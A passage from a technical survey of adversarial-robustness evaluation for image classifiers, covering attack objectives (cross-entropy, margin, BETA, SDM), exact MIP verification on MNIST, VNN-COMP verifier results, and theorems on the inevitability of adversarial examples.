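An attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not force up the quantity below it. (Robey and colleagues state the bound without dividing by ln 2. With natural logarithms that is not quite right, since a misclassified image can have a loss of 0.69, which is less than 1. Their argument survives because the division doesn't change which input has the highest loss.)

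Their example compares two sets of probabilities that a network might give to two inputs within the budget. With ten classes, it looks like this:

| True class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | eight at 0.10, one at 0.09 | 2.21 | −0.10 | right |
| 0.49 | one at 0.51, the rest near 0 | 0.71 | 0.04 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can select a correctly classified input over an adversarial example, because the loss depends only on the probability of the true class, and that probability can be lower for the correctly classified input. The margin between the true class and the most likely other class ranks the two inputs correctly.

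### What a given loss proves

Suppose a network with K classes gives the true class the probability p, so that the loss is −ln p. Ties count as errors.

- If the label is right, p is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1. It must be greater than 1/K, so the loss is below ln K.
- If the label is wrong, some wrong class has a probability of at least p. Together they add up to at most 1, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2.

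A loss of ln K or more therefore means the label is wrong, and a loss below ln 2 means it is right. Between these limits, the label can be right or wrong at the same loss. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, each gets less than p and the label is right. If one wrong class gets all of it, that class has more than p and the label is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limits.

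| Classes | Label certainly right below | Label certainly wrong from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be "arbitrarily large" without an error. This is true only if the number of classes can grow, as it does in their example. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a correctly classified image never has a loss above 2.30.

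With two classes the limits are equal, so the loss alone determines the label. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) studies this case, in which a single score determines both the loss and the label.

With K > 2 classes, a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy loss would still show, for some images, whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. If the highest loss is at least ln K, the attack has found one. If it is below ln 2, none exists. The result is inconclusive only when the highest loss is between these limits and the network correctly classifies the input that produces it.

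The same overlap makes loss a poor way to compare networks. Le and colleagues prove that a network with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with almost none. They also chose unmodified CIFAR-10 images on which two trained networks disagreed, and the network with the lower loss got the label wrong.

### A measured pair, and a complete example

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Sequential Difference Maximization*. They made two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original in ℓ∞ distance, and recorded the network's outputs.

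| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Total for the other eight classes | 49.51% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attack | failed | succeeded |

In the first version, almost half the probability went to eight classes that had no chance of being predicted. We can't tell from one pair how often this happens, or whether the model would also have correctly classified the input with the highest loss within the perturbation budget.

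Robey and colleagues work out an example where it is. The input is two numbers, x1 and x2, and the classifier gives three classes these scores:

A: −x2, B: −x1, C: x1

The input (0, −1) belongs to class A and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in ℓ2. If x1 changes by a and x2 by b, the scores become 1 − b, −a and a, and the loss is

ln(1 + (exp(a) + exp(−a)) · exp(b − 1))

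Increasing b lowers the score of class A. Moving a away from 0 raises one wrong class's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. This adds little to the loss and leaves less of the budget for b, so the loss is highest when the attacker uses the whole budget on b.

| Change (a, b) | Scores of A, B, C | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1 | right |
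| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.2 | right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 | wrong |

The same failure occurs at every budget between about 0.71 and 1. Below 0.71, no adversarial example exists. Above 1, the highest loss exceeds ln 3, so the input with that loss must be misclassified.

More restarts would not change where the search ends, because (0, 0.8) is the only local maximum, but they could still help by accident. A run that starts at (0.6, 0.1) and takes small steps passes through misclassified points on its way to (0, 0.8), so an attack that checks the label after each step would succeed. An attack that returns only its last point, like the faulty library code that Pintor and colleagues found, would report a failure.

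### Proposition 1: the largest margin settles the question

For each wrong class j, define its own margin at an input x′:

margin_j(x′) = z_j(x′) − z_y(x′)

Let M be the largest value of margin_j(x′) over all wrong classes and all inputs within the budget. Proposition 1 is Robey and colleagues' guarantee from the first section. If M is positive, the input where it occurs is an adversarial example. Otherwise, there are no adversarial examples within the budget.

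The proof has three cases. If M is positive, some allowed input gives a wrong class a higher logit than the true class, so the model mislabels it. If M is negative, the true class has the highest logit at every allowed input, so the label is always right. If M is 0, the best the attacker can do is a tie, which the proposition counts as correct but Le and colleagues count as an error.

This proof uses only the fact that the margin is positive when the label is wrong and negative when it is right, so it holds for any kind of network, and any other function with that property could replace the margin. Carlini and Wagner had imposed a similar condition on their penalties.

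An attack can succeed without finding the maximum margin M, since any positive margin is enough. M matters when the attack fails, because only the true maximum can show that there was no adversarial example to find. Determining the sign of M is exactly as hard as deciding whether an adversarial example exists.

The guarantee also applies only to individual images, not to averages over them. A network with margins of 0.1 and −5 on two images has an average margin of −2.45 and gets the first image wrong. A network with margins of −0.5 on both has a higher average but makes no errors.

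### Why climbing the margin can still fail

Gradient ascent on the margin can stop at a local maximum. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show that this can happen even with a linear classifier. In a version of their example with numbers added, the attacker chooses r between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes have these margins:

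B: −0.6 + 0.4r

C: −0.6 − 0.8r

The overall margin is the larger of the two, so it forms a V with its lowest point at r = 0. From any start to the right of 0, the attack climbs to r = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the label is correct. From any start to the left, it climbs to r = −1, where the margin is 0.2 and the label is wrong. A random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

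Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising the margin of each wrong class separately. The margin for C always increases as r decreases, so the attack on C reaches r = −1 from any starting point. They prove that this method always finds the largest margin when the model is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex and the attack runs at least once for each wrong class.

They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, ascent on the overall margin found an error in 96.16% of the classifiers that had one within reach. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach and 92.39% when only one was. A robust network leaves few wrong classes within reach, so this kind of failure may be more common on the networks that researchers most want to test.

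For deep networks there is no such guarantee, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better than the class-by-class attack. Ordinary PGD with well-chosen settings also did slightly better on a real network, the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, reducing its accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% under the class-by-class attack.

Robey and colleagues propose Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which uses the same plan. It runs projected gradient ascent on the margin of each wrong class and returns the change with the largest margin. They present Proposition 1 as an extension of the earlier theorem from linear models to all models. But that theorem is about what gradient ascent finds, while Proposition 1 is about the true maximum. Gradient ascent may miss that maximum on a neural network, so a failed run of BETA proves no more than a failed run of PGD.

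### How much the objective matters in practice

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the objective and kept the search the same. They ran PGD for 100 steps on 29 networks trained to resist attacks. One of their objectives was the probability margin, the highest probability among the wrong classes minus that of the true class. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging their results gives these robust accuracies:

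| Dataset | Networks | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by one to three percentage points on average, and by almost eight on one ImageNet network. But on three ImageNet networks, cross-entropy gave a slightly stronger attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single objective on average but was sometimes weaker than cross-entropy. Using both in the same run always gave a stronger attack than using either alone.

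The probability margin was the strongest of the three on every network. It is positive exactly when the ordinary margin is, so Proposition 1 applies to both, and the difference in strength must come from how well gradient ascent maximises each one. Carlini and Wagner's similar penalty f2 had failed on 82% of their instances. The probability margin probably works better here because networks trained to resist attacks tend to be less confident, so their probabilities stay further from the flat regions near 0 and 1.

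Maximising cross-entropy still has one advantage, in that it lowers the network's confidence in the true class. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) recommends this for attacking randomised defences, where a single wrong answer may not be enough.

### BETA against standard attacks

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. BETA took 30 steps per class from one start. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from 63.38% to 70.78% under BETA and from 63.35% to 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was weaker on all nine networks, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, but it was 5.11 times faster on average.

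This is a good result for such a simple attack, but BETA still missed some adversarial examples. On the network with the largest gap, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for at least 0.17% of the test images where BETA found none. With the same number of steps, an existing class-by-class attack, APGD-T, matched or slightly beat BETA on every network. The comparison therefore supports attacking each wrong class separately more than it supports BETA in particular.

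BETA's gains over ordinary PGD were larger. Robey and colleagues tested 14 saved versions of smaller networks with 10 steps of each attack. Robust accuracy was 0.6 to 4.3 points lower under BETA on 12 of them and slightly higher on the other two. The comparison favours BETA because it takes 10 steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 90 steps per image. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the whole gain, though, because on one network robust accuracy was 46.74% after 10 steps of PGD, 45.91% after 40 steps, and 43.64% under BETA.

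### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to avoid cases like their measured pair. It works in stages, each starting where the previous one ended:

1. Lower the probability of the true class. This has the same maximum as cross-entropy, but here it only provides a starting point.
2. Widen the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true class.
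3. In each later stage, also push down one of the less likely classes, so that its probability can go to the strongest wrong class.

While the attack is failing, the later stages maximise the ratio

(P_top − P_true) / (P_top − P_n)

where P_top is the highest probability among the wrong classes and P_n is the nth highest probability overall. The numerator is negative until the attack succeeds, so lowering P_n increases the denominator and brings the ratio closer to 0. The attack goes through five stages and then repeats the cycle.

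Liu and colleagues gave PGD and SDM 1,000 steps each and ran AutoAttack with its default settings. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for networks trained with four defences.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 17.89% | 49.15% | 53.02% | 53.30% |
| MART | 18.87% | 45.91% | 52.16% | 52.35% |
| HAT | 13.27% | 46.47% | 47.23% | 47.94% |
| LOAT | 15.70% | 45.31% | 48.41% | 48.72% |

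On average across all the tests, including those on CIFAR-100 and those with an ℓ2 budget, the error rate was 3.49 points higher under SDM than under PGD. Both attacks took the same number of steps, so the gain must come from SDM's objectives and the order in which it uses them.

Liu and colleagues call some of these figures attack success rates in their text, but the figures include images the network misclassified even without an attack. If those images stay misclassified under attack, the success rate on the TRADES network among images it originally classified correctly is about 38% for PGD and 43% for SDM.

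When Liu and colleagues replaced the PGD-based parts of AutoAttack with a version of SDM, the error rate on the TRADES network rose to 53.81%. SDM alone had therefore also failed on at least 0.5% of the test images, even though each had an adversarial example.

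## MNIST classifiers where every test image was settled exactly

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists within the allowed perturbation. It can therefore show how many adversarial examples two attacks both missed, whereas comparing the attacks only shows when one missed an example that the other found. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a verifier fast enough to settle all 10,000 MNIST test images for several small networks. They could then count the images on which PGD failed even though an adversarial example existed.

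### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems, so the task is to write "does an adversarial example exist?" in that form. Most of this is easy, because the budget and the valid pixel range are linear limits on each pixel, and the network's linear layers are equations. A last condition requires some wrong class to have a higher logit than the true class.

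The difficulty is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs 0 otherwise:

y = max(x, 0)

Suppose the verifier knows that the unit's input x lies between l and u. If u is 0 or less, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l is 0 or more, it is always on and y = x. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

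y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second limits x to 0 or less. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first limits x to 0 or more. The constraints therefore permit exactly the pairs of x and y that a ReLU can produce.

If the solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the pixel values among them are an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, that proof is a certificate.

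### Bounds, branches and a network with two units

A solver usually avoids trying every combination of switches by first letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a switch, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each setting.

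In a made-up example, the attacker chooses a single number r between −1 and 1, starting from r = 0, and the network has two ReLUs:

h1 = max(r, 0)

h2 = max(r − 0.2, 0)

margin = h1 − 2·h2 − 0.4

The quickest way to bound the margin is interval arithmetic, which treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. The linear program keeps track of r but allows fractional switches, so at r = 0.2 it lets h1 be as high as 0.6. Neither method can rule out a positive margin. Branching on the first switch does:

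| Method | Upper bound on the margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.6 | undecided |
| Linear program | 0.2 | undecided |
| First unit off (r ≤ 0) | −0.4 | no error here |
| First unit on (r ≥ 0) | −0.2 | no error here |

The last two rows together cover every allowed r, so they form a certificate. If the constant were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the second branch would reach a margin of 0.1 at r = 0.2, and the solver would return that input as an adversarial example.

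The same methods give l and u for every unit inside the network. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use the slower linear program only if a unit's sign is still uncertain, since a tighter bound doesn't help once they know the unit is always on or always off. They also drop any wrong class whose logit can't be the highest.

The method is practical only with these savings. One of their convolutional networks has 4,804 ReLUs, but at a budget of 0.1 only about 121 were unstable for an average image. The solver settled over 95% of the images without branching, and the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

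### How many adversarial examples PGD found

For five combinations of network and budget, the verifier settled every test image. Four are convolutional networks of the same design, each trained for its own budget with a method that makes certificates easier to find. The fifth is a fully connected network trained on PGD's adversarial examples. All budgets are in ℓ∞, and the percentages here are shares of all test images:

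| Network | Budget | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong or can be made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

In the first row, the remaining 95.62% of images have certificates. PGD came within 0.27 percentage points of the exact answer there, missing 27 images out of 10,000, compared with 976 in the last row.

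The error rates include images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which makes PGD look more thorough than it was. At a budget of 0.4, the network correctly classifies 7,387 images. PGD flips 1,309 of them, a success rate of 17.7%. A perfect attack would flip 2,285, or 30.9%. PGD therefore found an adversarial example for 57% of the correctly classified images that had one. The same calculation for all five gives:

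| Network | Budget | PGD's success rate | Highest possible success rate | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 89% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 88% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 12.8% | 16.2% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 17.7% | 30.9% | 57% |

PGD's success rate was higher on the networks where it found a smaller share of the vulnerable images. Its success rate of 2.3% on the first network was close to the best that any attack could do. A low success rate is therefore little evidence of an attack's quality unless the number of vulnerable images is known.

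### Which images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD, with one random start per image, nearly always succeeded when that distance was small and succeeded much less often when it was close to the budget. At the same distance, well inside the budget, PGD failed more often on networks trained for larger budgets.

They explain that a run succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the allowed region, the region probably contains few of them and few starting points that lead to one. The two-unit network with the constant 0.1 shows the effect. Any r between 0.1 and 0.3 is an adversarial example, and small steps from any start above 0 lead there. Below 0, both units are off, the gradient is 0 and PGD never moves, so one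 random start succeeds half the time.

More restarts would probably have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. The verifier proves that these examples exist, but it does not show whether PGD missed them because it searched poorly or because its objective was misleading. If the input with the highest cross-entropy is correctly classified, the gradient can lead PGD away from a misclassified input even when it starts nearby.

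Tjeng and colleagues also point out that relying on PGD alone is risky, because someone could train a network so that as many as possible of its nearest adversarial examples lie just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD without being robust.

### Measuring the shortest distance

A complete verifier can also test attacks that look for the smallest change. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier that extends a standard method for linear programs to ReLUs. Their procedure was a binary search:

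1. Run the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its distance is an upper limit on the minimum, and the lower limit is 0.
2. Ask Reluplex whether an adversarial example exists within a distance between the two limits.
3. If it finds one, lower the upper limit. If it proves there is none, raise the lower limit.
4. Stop when the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

They chose 10 MNIST images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, which makes 90 runs. They repeated this for two versions of a small network, one with ordinary training and one trained on adversarial examples, and for two norms, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). The network had three layers with 24 hidden units each, yet Reluplex timed out on 171 of the 360 runs. The distances below are means over the finished runs:

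| Training and norm | Runs finished, of 90 | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the row with only six finished runs, the attack's adversarial examples were on average within about 12% of the minimum distance. But in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. For one image of a 9, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target.

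Gradient descent missed the nearest adversarial example because it settled in a local minimum. This often happened because its first steps led away from that example. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues moved the starting point a small step towards the example, the descent reached it. Small steps in random directions did not help much, so restarting close to the original image is not a reliable fix.

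The finished runs may not represent the others. On the ordinary network with ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for finished runs and 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex had mostly finished the runs with smaller distances. Including the unfinished runs lowers the average improvement to 6.0%, but this understates how much the attack's distances could be improved. For a run that timed out, the average uses the shortest distance found so far, which may be far above the minimum.

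An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 12% can still fail at a fixed budget. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.098 and the attack finds one at 0.110, it fails at a budget of 0.1. This fits what Tjeng and colleagues saw with PGD, whose misses were concentrated among images with the nearest adversarial example just inside the budget.

The attack was accurate enough to compare the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ runs that finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. No future attack can find distances below these minimums, so the average improvement on these images is real, although the minimum distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases.

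### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result from the original Reluplex paper. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. It is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

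A proposed solution is easy to check because only linear constraints remain once each ReLU is specified as on or off. To prove that the problem is NP-hard, it is enough to show that networks can express a problem already known to be NP-complete. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems made this way. Each network has one input per variable, between 0 for false and 1 for true, and a single hidden layer with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. A network of that size can work as follows. For the clause above, one unit computes

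max(C − A − B, 0)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The two units for variable A compute

max(A, 0) − max(2A − 1, 0)

which is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The margin combines them:

margin = 0.5 − (sum over clauses) − K·(sum over variables)

If K is the number of clauses, and no variable appears twice in a clause, an in-between value always lowers the margin at least as much as it raises it. The margin can then be positive only if some assignment makes every clause true. This network correctly classifies the input with every value at 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, that input has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that is fast on all networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

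NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables each. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable units predicted solving time better than network size did. Two of their networks each had 4,804 ReLUs, but one averaged 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

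### What incomplete verifiers leave undecided

An incomplete verifier saves time by replacing the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no errors, the verifier certifies the image. If it contains an error, the image stays undecided, because the network may not be able to produce that output.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give a small example of how a fractional switch allows outputs that a ReLU cannot produce. The ReLU receives x1 + x2 − 1.5, where both inputs range from 0 to 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 it receives −0.5 and outputs 0, but the four constraints with a fractional switch allow an output of 0.25. With more inputs, this excess can grow without limit. Anderson and colleagues derive extra constraints that remove it for a single unit,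 and these made their solver faster by orders of magnitude on some problems.

On one of the five MNIST networks, at a budget of 0.4, an earlier incomplete verifier had certified 37.51% of the images, and PGD left 60.78% correctly classified. That left 23.27% of the images undecided. Exact verification found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 9.76% of all images and showed that the other 13.51% were robust, so the true robust accuracy is 51.02%. On the other four networks, between 75% and 89% of the undecided images were robust. An undecided image on these five networks was therefore more likely to be robust than vulnerable, but the proportion varied too much to guess the true robust accuracy from the certified and PGD accuracies.

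A complete verifier with a time limit can also leave images undecided. Tjeng and colleagues stopped after 1,200 seconds per image, and on one fully connected network they ran out of time for 16.45% of the test set. They could show only that the network misclassified, or could be made to misclassify, between 14.36% and 30.81% of the images. An incomplete verifier had certified 372 of the undecided images as robust, which would lower the upper bound to 27.09%.

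The choice of solver also matters. For the convolutional network at 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi found the exact adversarial error rate, 4.38%. The free solver GLPK could only place it between 3.50% and 7.30%, and found errors on fewer images than PGD had.

### How far verifiers reach in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have since moved well beyond MNIST. The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs them on shared problems with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon. α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, which is fast on graphics processors, and tightens them by gradient ascent instead of solving a full linear program at each step. When the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem, for example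 on whether a ReLU is on or off, and builds that choice into the next round of bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues list these results for α,β-CROWN on image classifiers:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Certified | Adversarial example found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
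| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

None of these rows gives a robust accuracy. The organisers of the first three sets had removed images that a simple verifier could certify, so the rest are harder than average. The VGG16 set has only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker can change only one pixel, so results on it do not show that α,β-CROWN can handle every network with 138 million parameters.

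For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team had also removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts before the competition. The verifier then settled 125 of the 200 remaining problems, and all 125 were robust, so PGD had failed on those images because no adversarial example existed within the perturbation budget. That budget was only 1/255, though, and the 75 unsettled problems may include some where an adversarial example exists and PGD missed it.

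### When a certificate is wrong

Verifiers sometimes issue false certificates. In the 2025 competition, a verifier called NNV certified 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's certificates were wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be the reason. Another set contained 50 problems, each with an adversarial example designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while NeuralSAT wrongly certified 12 of the problems and CORA 18. The α,β-CROWN team had designed that set, so its perfect score is less informative than the other verifiers' false certificates.

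Rounding can also make a certificate wrong even when the verification method is correct. Most verifiers analyse networks in exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce slightly different logits.

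Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat certificates from MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the darkened image closest to an error.
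3. Add random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, within the budget, until the network as it actually runs gives a wrong label.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which paired 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five implementations of the same arithmetic. The success rate was 10% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. It was highest, at 50%, for an implementation that trades accuracy for speed.

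Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image so that the certificate barely held, so their rates do not imply that a quarter of published certificates are false. Few ordinary test images are likely to be that close to the limit, and false certificates would probably change the exact figures for the MNIST networks very little. But an attacker who can choose the input can look for such cases, and the certificate guarantees nothing against that attacker.

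Incomplete verifiers have some protection because their bounds are loose. One of them, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. When Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they obtained a false certificate from CROWN too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a simpler example, a network with two weights so small that a certifier rounded the network's sensitivity to its input down to 0. The certifier then approved every output at every budget, including an exact tie between the two classes.

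Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a slightly larger budget than necessary guarantees nothing, because the rounding error has no fixed limit across networks. A verifier can round every bound in the safe direction, but the result then holds only for one way of running the network, and a faster library or a different chip may invalidate it. Kaulen and colleagues encountered adversarial examples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with exact checks and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. Networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values avoid the problem, since rounding to the nearest allowed value removes the error, but as of 2020 researchers had studied their training and verification much less.

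## Theorems on whether a small perturbation must exist

A classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary, so no perturbation can change its output. Any theorem that guarantees small adversarial perturbations must therefore exclude this classifier or count its ordinary mistakes as adversarial examples. Some theorems hold for any classifier if the data spread widely over a high-dimensional space, while others assume a neural network with random weights and hold for any data. All of them allow exceptions, and some inputs to trained networks have no adversarial example, as with the certified MNIST images.

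### Two meanings of success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that papers use the term "adversarial example" for different events. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier labels the changed input differently from the original. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the classifier's label for the changed input differs from the true label of that changed input. (A third definition uses the true label of the original input.)

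Whether an adversarial perturbation exists can depend on whether the attack must change the classifier's prediction or cause an error. Suppose each input is a string of bits, the true label is 1 if the first four bits are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier always answers 0. This classifier is wrong on one input in 16. No attack can change its prediction, but setting the first four bits to 1 always produces an error and takes only two flips on average. A perfect classifier has no errors for an attacker to find, but its prediction changes whenever the attacker crosses the true boundary between classes.

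The definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, as should be the case for photographs. The theorems below often concern larger perturbations, or inputs that look like noise, so a changed prediction is not always a mistake.

### Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the boundary

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest proof for inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distances measured along the surface.

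1. Pick a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere, where it gives other labels, then covers at least half.
2. Expand that other part by adding every point within a distance ε of it.
3. Apply the isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter. Here it means that a set covering at least half the sphere grows at least as much as a half-sphere would.
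4. Use a known result for the half-sphere, whose expansion covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the whole.
5. Call an input of class c safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no other label lies within ε. Safe inputs must lie outside the expansion, so they fit into the small part of the sphere that remains.

The theorem follows from multiplying the size of that remaining part by V_c, the highest density of class c relative to a uniform spread over the sphere. If we draw a random input from class c, then with probability at least

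1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

the classifier either mislabels it already or gives another label to some point within ε. For ε = 0.1, a tenth of the input's norm, the bound gives these values in the dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| V_c | n = 784 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.75% | 99.99999% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 99.999% |
| 10 million | no guarantee | no guarantee |

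In the first row, V_c = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere, but the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to it. The classifier therefore mislabels at least half of the class before any attack. The second row is a fairer case. Ten classes that each fill a tenth of the sphere evenly have V_c = 10, and a classifier could label all of them correctly. But if those ten classes leave no gaps, a perfect classifier changes its prediction only where the true label also changes. The theorem still applies to this classifier, even though it makes no errors.

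A constant classifier is also consistent with the theorem. If it always outputs A, class A covers the whole sphere, so the theorem does not apply to A. It still applies to class B, whose inputs are all misclassified without any perturbation.

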